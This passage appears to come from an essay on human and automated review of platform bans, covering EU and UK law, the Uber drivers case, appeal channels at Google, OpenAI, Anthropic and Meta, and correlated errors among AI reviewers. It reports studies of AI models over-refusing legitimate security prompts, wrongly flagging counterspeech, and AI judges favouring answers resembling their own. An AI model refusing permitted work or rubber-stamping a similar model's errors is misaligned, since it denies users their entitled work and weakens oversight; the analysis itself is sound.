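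Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is stronger. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. Facebook already had about 15,000 moderators, who worked to rigid procedures and demanding quotas. People who check a program's output tend to defer to it, a habit known as automation bias, and a heavier workload would make them defer more. The DSA contains almost no rules on these workers' pay, training or conditions. Griffin and Stallman also doubt that a glance at a comment by a badly paid worker on another continent serves the commenter's dignity.

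Reviewers would have to read only the complaints, so the task is smaller than the removal figures suggest. Suppose one in a thousand of those comment removals led to a complaint, and a reviewer spent three minutes on each. The 1.16 million complaints would take 58,000 hours, or about 120 full-time reviewers for the quarter. At one complaint per hundred removals, YouTube would need about 1,200 reviewers, and at one per ten, about 12,000. A large company could afford the first figure easily and the second with some difficulty. Article 23 could also reduce the load, because it requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the complaints of people who keep filing manifestly unfounded ones. These rates are invented, though, and a platform that made complaining easier would raise the real one.

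Griffin and Stallman would instead spend the money on a smaller, better-paid group of policy experts, who would study representative samples of decisions, learn what triggers the classifier, and correct it. If the classifier confused news reports about terrorism with recruitment propaganda, an expert would identify the features that separate the two, and developers would add them to the classifier. Anyone who lost an account could talk to a human representative, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts. If the classifier had caused a wrongful closure, staff would relabel the training material that caused the error.

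Sampling is good at finding faults that affect many people. If experts study a random 5,000 of a million complaints, a fault behind 1% of them will turn up about 50 times, and the company can then fix it for all 10,000 people. But sampling will usually miss an error that only one person can prove, because a user with a purchase receipt, for example, has a one in 200 chance that an expert sees their complaint.

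So Griffin and Stallman have a better argument about what the law should require than about what it does require. The text is better read as requiring a person to take some part in every decision on a complaint, though that person needn't start afresh or spend long on it. One trained employee could presumably approve the rejection of 300 near-identical spam complaints together. Griffin and Stallman's special treatment of lost accounts is sensible because a user loses more with an account than with a comment, as in the example with invented cost figures. But Article 20 lists account closures alongside hidden posts and sets one standard for both. The best textual basis for a difference is the Article 20(4) duty to handle complaints diligently, which plausibly requires more care when the user has more to lose.

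### The Uber drivers

Even Griffin and Stallman want personal review for the kind of loss Uber's drivers suffered when the company closed their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of its employees had to agree before Uber closed a driver's account. A group of drivers who had lost their accounts denied the fraud and went to court in Amsterdam. They argued that the decisions were solely automated, which would entitle them under the GDPR to information about the logic behind the decisions. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's description of its risk team and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

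The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. The drivers had received standard messages, nobody had heard their side before Uber closed their accounts, and Uber had said too little about the qualifications of the employees involved. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached the decisions.

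Uber lost because it couldn't prove that its employees had made a difference, which is a narrower ruling than some accounts suggest. The court didn't find that two employees can never be enough, or that the drivers were innocent. Another company with the same procedure and better records might win. But the case shows that counting the people involved is the wrong test. A second employee adds little if both see only the fraud signals that the software selected and both usually agree with it.

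### What a real reviewer needs

A real review requires a reviewer who can see the facts that would change her mind, has the competence to understand them and the time to read them, and has the power to reverse the decision. If any one of these is missing, the review is ineffective.

The information has to include the evidence as well as the software's account of it. Bank staff can trace a simple scoring rule, but with a complex model they usually depend on a second program that estimates which inputs mattered. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) argues that such estimates may be inaccurate or create misplaced trust, and that they are too unreliable to use for identifying or overturning unfair decisions. An Uber reviewer would learn more from the trip records and the driver's explanation than from a list of the factors that raised the driver's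 fraud score.

Several newer laws include parts of this list. California's privacy regulator finished rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements below. Under the rules, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business without such a person must generally let people opt out of the technology, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result and must consider what they submit.

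These rules leave large gaps. For some decisions about hiring, admissions, work assignments and pay, a business doesn't have to offer either the opt-out or the appeal if its technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rules cover only finance, housing, education, work and healthcare, so they don't apply when a Californian loses an ordinary social media account.

Britain has moved away from the general ban it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, allows most significant decisions to be solely automated, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful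 human involvement". It doesn't specify how much involvement is meaningful, but it requires considering how far the decision rests on profiling, and it lets ministers add to the definition by regulation. Uber's procedure would be as hard to classify under the British wording as under the European.

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals directly with Uber's situation. It covers people who find work through apps, including the self-employed, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Under Article 11, a worker can get an explanation, discuss the facts with a contact person, and request a review, which the platform must answer in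 writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which is the kind of repair Griffin and Stallman want.

The directive also covers decisions that an automated system only supports. An app company therefore can't remove the right to a review by properly involving a person in the first decision, as it can under Article 22 of the GDPR. The British and Californian rules have the same gap as the GDPR.

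Reviewers' time gets the least attention in all these texts. A moderator who handles 400 complaints in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, whatever her training and authority. Giving her five minutes for each would cut the number she handles to 96 and roughly quadruple the cost per complaint. The directive's requirement for enough staff comes closest to a rule about time. The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner, which helps the person waiting but puts more pressure on the reviewer.

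### A human, but an independent one?

None of these laws expressly requires the reviewer to be independent of the organisation that made the first decision. The GDPR and the British Act make the controller responsible for human intervention. A Californian business picks its own reviewer, and a company that finds workers through an app reviews its own decisions. The DSA requires qualified staff for internal complaints, but it expressly requires independence, including financial independence, only of the outside bodies that can hear disputes under Article 21.

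They don't expressly require a different person within the organisation either, whereas *Goldberg* required a welfare official who had taken no part in the original decision. The omission matters little when a program decided first, because any employee who reviews the case is new to it. It matters more under the Platform Work Directive, where a human being must make the original decision to close an account. If a manager closes a driver's account on Monday and the driver asks for a review, the wording of Article 11 doesn't stop the same manager from answering on Friday. National legislators can add a rule against this, and a court might read one into the DSA's duty to handle complaints in a diligent and non-arbitrary way.

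Unlike the other laws, the directive requires that staff who oversee the automated systems be protected from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing that job. An employee who overrides the software 50 times in a month still works for the company that bought it, but the company may not punish her for the overrides.

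## Reaching the channel and getting a complaint through the filter

None of these reviewers can help a driver who never learns of the decision, or whose complaint a spam filter deletes. Losses at the early steps multiply. Suppose the platform in the earlier example bans all 4,995 innocent account holders that its classifier flagged. Say 60% of them see the notice, 80% of those can still open the appeal form, and half of those fill it in. An intake filter lets 70% of the complaints through, and a reviewer corrects 80% of the wrongful bans that arrive. With these invented figures, the share of innocent people who get their accounts back is

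$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.134,$$

or about 671 people. A perfect reviewer would raise that to 839. Keeping the imperfect reviewer but getting the notice to 90% of people would raise it to 1,007. A platform that already has decent reviewers may do more good by fixing its email.

### Notice

Michigan's unemployment agency failed at this step with MIDAS, the system behind its false accusations of fraud. The agency sent questions about suspected fraud to the online accounts that people had used to claim benefits. Many of these people had since found work and had no reason to log in. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system treated their silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

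Technology companies don't always promise even that much notice. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says the company "may notify" a user of a penalty and the reasons for it. When Google closes an account, the user gets an error message at the next sign-in, and in some cases Google also sends an email or text message. The error message reaches people who use the account every day but, like the Michigan notices, misses those who rarely open it. Sending the notice somewhere outside the disputed account is safer, though this takes some planning at Google because the closed account often contains the person's main mailbox.

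The notice also has to give a reason that the person can answer. On 28 November 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account that millions of people saw. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had told him the account seemed to be one of several used together to break its rules, and that a bot might have created it. Two days after the post, Google said publicly that its automated checks for hijacking and abuse had made a mistake. Noah attributed the ban to leaving the account idle for a long time and then starting a trial. If he was right, proving that he was human would have answered the accusation in the notice without explaining the pattern that triggered the flag.

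### A route that survives the penalty

A ban can block a user from appealing as well as from using the rest of the account. Anthropic avoids this by letting banned users log in to appeal, export data or delete the account. The login shows that the person appealing controls the account, and it keeps strangers from filing appeals in someone else's name. But the appeal form has no public version, so people who have lost their password or had their account stolen can't use it. Anthropic may also restrict which data a banned user can see and export, depending on the violation, so a user might have to argue about a conversation they can't reread. People who dispute a warning rather than a ban write to an email address.

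OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email that announces the penalty. A user who can't open that email can use a public form, and one who never received it can ask for help through a support chat. This arrangement depends less on the closed account than Anthropic's does. Its weakness is that OpenAI asks for the user's ID and organisation ID, which few people write down before they need them. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by sending manifestly unfounded notices. That is a reasonable defence against large numbers of junk complaints, but it might deter an honest user who isn't sure whether she broke a rule.

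The owner of a disabled Google account can appeal by signing in and selecting "Start Appeal". For some kinds of violation, Google reviews at most two appeals, according to its page *Your account is disabled*. The second appeal can include more information and goes to a Google reviewer, and Google closes any later ones. Someone who leaves receipts out of a hurried first appeal can still get a reviewer to look at them by including them in the second, but someone who doesn't know about the limit may waste both appeals.

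The companies' appeal routes also depend on one another. A disabled Google account can't receive the email with OpenAI's appeal link, so OpenAI's public form matters most to someone who has lost both accounts. The owner of a disabled Google account also can't use "Sign in with Google" on other companies' sites, and so may lose access to any appeal form those companies put behind a login.

Noah's suspension alarmed other developers because one flag from Google can cut them off from their mail, files and photos, along with the password resets for everything else, while losing an account with an AI coding company only deprives them of a tool. Noah suffered little damage because the account was a secondary one and Google restored it within a day. But Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and a direct contact at Google DeepMind, while most people in his position have only the appeal form.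 IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reports that even Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied in public.

Google responded partly by limiting how far a penalty can spread. Noah had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, and many developers assumed that the tool had caused the ban. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, reports that under new Antigravity terms, a user who commits a violation can lose access to that tool but not to the wider Google account, and can appeal to restore access. This is good design because a person who loses one tool can still receive a notice by email and use their files to prove their case.

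The new terms wouldn't have helped Noah, however, because his suspension came from the security system, not Antigravity's rules. Security closures are harder to confine, because a thief who has taken over an account could reset the owner's other passwords if the mail stayed open. Google is also expanding verification by text message, which fits his case better. It lets more people clear a suspension themselves by phone, which still works when the account is closed, but it doesn't help people with no phone number on file.

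### Complaints about closed Meta accounts

Many more people have reported similar failures after losing their Meta accounts. They wrote to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions from outside the company. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) is the Board's first ruling on a permanent ban. The Board upheld Meta's decision to close an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after its user posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

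It also received more than 750 eligible public comments, mostly from users who thought Meta had wrongly closed their accounts or didn't understand why it had. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some had found no way to appeal, and others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. A few had opened a new account just to buy Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock support, and still got no useful help. Some then lost the new account too, because Meta forbids banned users from opening another.

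These comments can't show how common the failures are. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, and the Board calls many of the accounts anecdotal. Meta's own appeal records can't show it either, because the failures described would keep people from appearing in them. The appeal totals that Anthropic publishes have the same problem, since they leave out anyone who never reached the form.

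The journalist had trouble reaching anyone too. She complained to Meta employees she knew, and they raised the matter internally. Meta's first review removed a different post, which had insulted her, and only the second found the bullseyes. The Board noted that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. Her case and Noah's suggest that large companies' official channels are so weak that personal connections matter a great deal, whether a person wants an account closed or reopened.

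Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta. It wants companies to tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, on a dashboard that still works after a ban. Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, perhaps with tags such as "it's satire". The Board considers an appeal ineffective if it runs the same inputs through the same automated process. A text box is a simple way to fix part of that problem, because it lets users give the reviewer new information, which a form with only a button does not.

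The Board asked companies to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation is enough to close an account, but didn't call for it in every appeal. This leaves open who identifies the edge cases. If the disputed classifier does, the mistakes it makes with high confidence will never reach a person.

The Board's own channel is narrow because its charter doesn't let it take appeals from people who have lost their accounts. Meta itself referred the Instagram case. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another case on 2 December, about a profile that showed Romanian fascist leaders. Meta referred that one too, and said the account's owner had never appealed.

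### Quoting what the filter forbids

Software may filter and sort a complaint before anyone reads it. This is a problem for people who dispute a filter's decision, because they often have to repeat the words it blocked.

A filter that reacts to a phrase alone will block both a threat that contains the phrase and a complaint that quotes the threat. It misses the distinction philosophers make between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. Someone who writes that a slur appeared in her inbox is mentioning the slur. A user who writes, "You removed my comment for containing this phrase, but I was quoting the man who threatened me," is also mentioning the phrase.

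Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often this happens with counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false statements. They collected 1,826 pairs, each a harmful statement and a reply to it. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged about three and a half words. They then asked several systems whether each text was hateful or, in a second set, misinformation. An ideal system would flag every original statement and no replies.

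| System | Replies wrongly flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 with instructions on use and mention | 1.6% | 22.4% |

The hate test was small, and the margin of error on GPT-4's 8.9% is about five percentage points. On misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2% of the replies. Confusion between use and mention seems to explain much of this wrongful flagging. Across both subjects, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it had, in a separate test, misclassified as use, but only 4.5% of those it had correctly classified as mention.

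GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of the hate replies that contained quotation marks and 7.2% of those that didn't. Judging from the percentages, probably only seven hate replies had quotation marks, and people who quote word for word may be quoting worse language, so the marks themselves may not be the cause. The pattern was the same in the misinformation set, at 25.0% and 9.8%. Systems also made fewer errors on that set when the writer condemned the false claim in strong terms such as "lies" or "fake". A calm complaint with an exact quotation, which is what a reviewer would most like to receive, may therefore be more likely to be flagged than an angry one.

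The last row of the table shows an easy improvement. Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples, and told it to reason step by step before answering. Wrongful flags fell by more than four fifths, but the model missed slightly more real hate.

Models have improved greatly since 2024, but the problem persists. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models in September on a standard set of hateful and harmless statements. All four scored above 95% overall, but one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quoted hate to challenge it (about 16%). Its explanations often identified the quotation, yet it flagged the text anyway. Across the whole test, it gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors, so a company that sent only the model's low-confidence cases to a person would miss most of its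 mistakes.

A written instruction may not fix this in every system. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. These slurs are used rather than mentioned, but the paper tested the same remedy, adding a definition to the prompt. The definition brought some models closer to the judgment of community members but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. It also lowered the hate scores that ShieldGemma, a moderation model, gave to both reclaimed and hateful posts. This reduces wrongful flags, but the effect is more like raising the threshold for a flag than making the model better at telling the posts apart. All these models are at least a generation old, so the result is a reason for a company to test its own filter before relying on a prompt.

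Even a low average error rate is a poor guide to how accurately a model will screen complaints. If a platform had used MiniMax on those 173 texts, only the 27 writers it wrongly flagged would have had anything to dispute. If each of them pasted their text into a complaint form screened by the same model, every complaint would contain a text the model had already misclassified. The rest of the complaint's wording might change some results, but the error rate could be far above 16%.

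An intake filter can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a report of real abuse. Two of the four models that Wang and Song tested missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model read "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but treated the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. If a platform sorted abuse reports with such a model, more reports from women would end up at the back of the queue.

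### Four ways to receive one complaint

In April 2026 Helton, a security worker, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to find interesting patterns in some new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic's filter blocked the prompt. Helton (2026) reproduces the message he received in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. It linked to a form for Anthropic's access programme for security workers, which people can use to request different treatment in future, based on how they use Claude, but not a ruling on the blocked prompt.

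Suppose Helton had wanted to dispute the block itself. A company could receive his complaint in four ways.

| Intake design | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the complaint as usual | Staff, from junk and harmful material | Blocking the complaint for the same reason as the prompt |
| Don't filter it | The user's access to a reviewer | Floods of junk, infected files, distressing images |
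| Label it but let it through | Access, with a warning for staff | A label that prejudices the reviewer or delays the case |
| Cite a request number | Access, and an exact record of the prompt | Dependence on the company's records |

Putting complaints through the usual filter is the easiest option to set up and the most likely to lose a user's complaint. If the user pastes in the original prompt, the filter receives the same words again. Explaining why the prompt was legitimate might not help either. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from a contest in which students defended computer networks against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, yet three AI models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation or the contest, and 11.6% of the others. When a prompt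 with such a mention also contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", the refusal rate rose to 50%.

Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when the request was already sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. Campbell and colleagues therefore rewrote refused prompts without those statements, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because the models' answers can vary between tries. These were also refusals by chatbots, and a complaint filter might behave differently. Still, a reviewer needs to see a sentence like "I test companies' defences for a living", and no company should assume that its filter will treat it as harmless.

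Filtering complaints is also risky when a company counts flags. Anthropic warns business customers when violations across their whole account pass certain thresholds. If a company included flagged complaints in such a count, a user who quoted a blocked prompt to dispute it would add to the record against him.

Unfiltered complaints can do little harm if they are plain text read by a human reviewer. Anthropic's filter exists to stop Claude from answering a harmful question, and a reviewer reads the question without answering it. The risk grows if the form accepts attachments, if the dispute is about images of abuse, or if an AI program with the power to change accounts reads the complaints first. For a text complaint like Helton's that goes to a person, limits on length and the number of complaints per account would deal with most of the junk.

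Labelling keeps the complaint and gives the reviewer some warning. A label such as "contains code, open as plain text" is useful, but one such as "94% likely to be malicious" repeats the disputed decision just before the reviewer makes a new one, which risks automation bias. The company could hide the score until the reviewer has written down an initial view.

Labelling complaints as risky can also block them in practice, even if nobody intends it. Suppose 1,000 complaints arrive each day, the filter labels 100 of them as risky, and staff have time to read 900. If staff leave the labelled ones until last, they will never read any of them, yet the company could truthfully report that its filter blocks no complaints.

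With a request number, Helton could write, "Request 48213 was a question about Git settings, and I think the block was a mistake." That sentence shouldn't trigger a filter. The reviewer opens the stored prompt and sees exactly what Helton typed, so Helton can't change it later and doesn't need his own copy. The company has to tie each number to an account so that nobody can make staff open a stranger's conversation by guessing a number. It also has to keep the record, and the user has to trust that the record is accurate.

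For a blocked prompt, the best arrangement is probably a request number plus a box for the user's reasons, where the filter can label what he writes but not block it. The number means he doesn't have to quote the prompt, and he can use the box to add facts that the record lacks, such as his job. The number belongs in the block message. The message Helton received had a token in its link to the form, so a company can attach an identifier at that point.

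Request numbers work less well for closed accounts. Noah had no single request to cite, because Google's system had reacted to a pattern of behaviour. A company can number the decision instead and print it in the notice. But people who never received a notice, as in Michigan, would have no number, so the form has to accept complaints without one.

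## When a second decision is independent of the first

Suppose 1,000 people lose their accounts because of a classifier's mistakes, and all their complaints reach a reviewer. If the reviewer is wrong about 10% of cases, and its errors are independent of the classifier's, 900 people get their accounts back. If the reviewer has the same overall error rate but tends to misjudge the same accounts as the classifier, repeating 70% of the classifier's errors, only 300 do.

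Independence here means that the reviewer is unlikely to repeat an error the classifier has made. Accuracy is how often the reviewer is right about cases in general, so a company can measure it precisely and still not know how many wrongful bans its appeals will correct.

### Equal accuracy, unequal appeals

Imagine that a company tests both reviewers on 10,000 ordinary cases, of which the classifier got 1,000 wrong.

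| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer who shares errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the 1,000 cases the classifier got wrong | 100 | 700 |
| Mistakes on the 9,000 cases the classifier got right | 900 | 300 |
| All mistakes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases where reviewer and classifier agree | 8,200 | 9,400 |

Both reviewers score 90%. The one who shares the classifier's errors may look better, having overturned only 300 correct decisions and agreed with the classifier 94% of the time. A manager who trusts the classifier could easily promote the wrong reviewer.

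If the classifier and the reviewer each err at rate $e$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors (0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they always coincide), then

$$\text{repeat rate} = e + \rho(1-e).$$

The reviewer who shares errors has a $\rho$ of about 0.67, which gives a repeat rate of $0.1 + 0.67 \times 0.9 \approx 0.7$. The share of wrongful decisions that a review corrects is 1 minus the repeat rate, and this share determined whether a review was worth its cost in the earlier example.

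A reviewer needs both independence and accuracy. A coin toss is perfectly independent, and it would correct 500 of the 1,000 wrongful bans, more than the reviewer who shares the first system's errors. But it would also reverse half of the correct bans.

### What each reviewer shares with the classifier

| Reviewer | What the reviewer shares with the classifier | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
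| Same model, same file | Training, rules and evidence | Only random variation in its answers |
| Same model, new evidence | Training and rules | Facts that the user supplies |
| Different model, same file | Evidence, rules and often much of the training data | Different training |
| Person shown the verdict | Evidence, rules and the verdict itself | Knowledge of the world, if she uses it |
| Person not shown the verdict | Evidence and rules | Her own reading of the case |
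| Outside body | Often the company's file and rules | Different staff, different interests, sometimes new evidence |

The list is ordered roughly from the least independent reviewer to the most, but the order depends on what went wrong. When a bank has recorded a false debt figure, as in Aisha's case, the same program with the correct figure will make a better decision than an outside body that relies on the false one.

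Running the same model again adds almost nothing. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, against 0.59 for answers from two different models. These correlations are between the sizes of numerical errors, so they don't directly show how often a second decision would repeat a mistaken ban. They suggest that using a different model is a real improvement on rerunning the same one, but that its errors are still far from independent of the first model's.

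Human reviewers can also repeat their own earlier judgments. The Oversight Board asked Meta to stop its reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions, and to do so without closing more appeals automatically. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* lists the company's January 2026 response as "Assessing Feasibility", and the work was still in progress in August. The second condition matters because disqualifying some reviewers leaves fewer people to hear each appeal, and a company short of reviewers may let software close the appeals they can't hear.

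### Do different models make different mistakes?

When two language models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, using 349 models and about 12,000 questions from HuggingFace, and 71 models and about 14,000 questions from Helm. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace. Picking at random among the wrong answers would have given 33% on Helm and 13% on HuggingFace. These results are evidence against the assumption, common among companies, that a model from another developer will make different mistakes.

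Changing supplier is a weak remedy, because two models from the same developer agreed only about 7 percentage points more often on HuggingFace, and 2 on Helm, than models from different developers. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for developer and, where they had the data, for design and size. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

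They also simulated a job market in which each employer picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have gotten none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of those rejections were errors. But a user whose appeal goes to one model after another is in a similar position to an applicant whom every employer's model ranks low.

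The leaderboard figures are of limited use for appeals because a ban is either right or wrong, so two models that are both wrong about it always agree. The relevant measure is how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that comes closer. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

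$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, but the simple version is enough for a yes-or-no decision. In the table of 10,000 cases, chance agreement is 82%. The independent reviewer therefore scores 0, and the one who shares errors scores $(0.94 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.67$.

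Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. One large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher when both took the questions as multiple choice (51% against 41%). If that tendency carries over to appeals, a reviewing model will be more likely to uphold a mistaken ban when it would have made the same mistake.

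The researchers also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The study relies on multiple-choice tests to measure similarity, and it can't establish a cause because nobody knows how to make a model less like the others without making it worse.

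Newer models fit the trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers to a prompt was better. On 400 pairs from a general test, the three models were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a collection made for safety training, they were right 71% of the time, with a correlation of 0.60. By the formula above, a second model would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors on the general test and 72% on the safety test. The 70% repeat rate in the opening example is therefore realistic. Out of 1,000 wrongful bans, the second model would correct roughly 400 at the general test's rate and 280 at the safety test's rate.

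Smaller models that anyone can download were much more independent. The average error correlation between one of these and a leading model was only 0.07 on the general test. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, on a task where guessing scores 50%. A version of the formula for unequal error rates gives these approximate results:

| Reviewer of a leading model's decisions | Wrongful bans corrected, per 1,000 | Correct bans reversed, per 1,000 |
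|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 400 | 35 |
| Small downloadable model | 560 | 330 |
| Coin toss | 500 | 500 |

No company would accept the small model to judge appeals. The other leading model is usable, but it leaves 600 of the 1,000 people banned.

### Why a panel of models doesn't help much

An obvious response is to ask more models and let them vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a reading task, in which they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. A standard formula converts $n$ voters with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

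$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

The panel's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If they had been independent, that would be expected on less than one item. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel.

People also make overlapping mistakes. On the same three datasets, Kohli puts the human figure between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so human reviewers are more independent than models on this measure but far from perfectly independent. Many of the sentences are also ambiguous enough that people disagree about them, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible minority readings. Many disputed posts are ambiguous in the same way.

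*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the test questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A company that sent every appeal to 15 models would nearly always get the right answer from at least one of them, but would have no reliable way to tell which answer was right.

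A second automated review may not correct the first system's most confident errors, even if it uses a different kind of model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all of a specialised grading model's confident errors, even when set to high effort. If a classifier wrongly bans someone with high confidence, that person may benefit least from a second automated review.

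None of these experiments used real bans. Platforms have the data to measure how often one moderation model repeats another's mistakes, and could do so in an afternoon.

### People who see the machine's answer

A human reviewer brings knowledge that no classifier has, but automation bias may stop her from using it if she sees the classifier's decision before making her own.

Suppose a reviewer who works alone repeats 10% of the classifier's errors. If she accepts the verdict without checking in a third of cases, her repeat rate rises to $1/3 + 2/3 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, and she corrects 600 wrongful bans instead of 900. That is a serious loss, but she would still do better than the second leading model in the table unless she accepted more than half of the verdicts without checking.

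How often people defer to an automated system seems to depend a lot on how much effort it takes to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Many review tools probably make this worse. If upholding a ban takes one click and reversing it requires a written justification, the reviewer has a reason to uphold it that has nothing to do with the case. Requiring a sentence of explanation for either decision would remove that reason.

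Training and timing may help people keep their own judgment independent of an automated system's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people first made their own identification and then saw what an AI system advised. The rate of switching from a correct answer to the system's wrong one was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Both rates are low, perhaps because people had already committed to an answer, but the experiment didn't include a group who saw the advice first for comparison. The cadets were also reluctant to follow the system when it was right.

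The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them problems in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also tested experts this way, and they found only weak bias.

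This is encouraging for appeals to a well-trained specialist with time to read the file, but less so for appeals to a moderator with 72 seconds per complaint. She knows the job, but she is paid to get through cases quickly, which is also why the online workers made so little effort, according to the survey. Adding a colleague who sees the same verdict doesn't help much either, and this was part of the problem with Uber's two-person rule.

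Hiding the verdict also slows the review. When a classifier flags one sentence in 10,000 messages, seeing that sentence saves the reviewer an hour of searching. The company could show her the sentence and withhold only the score and the proposed penalty. The classifier's selection would still influence where she looks, so she also needs access to the rest of the file.

### The case for machine review

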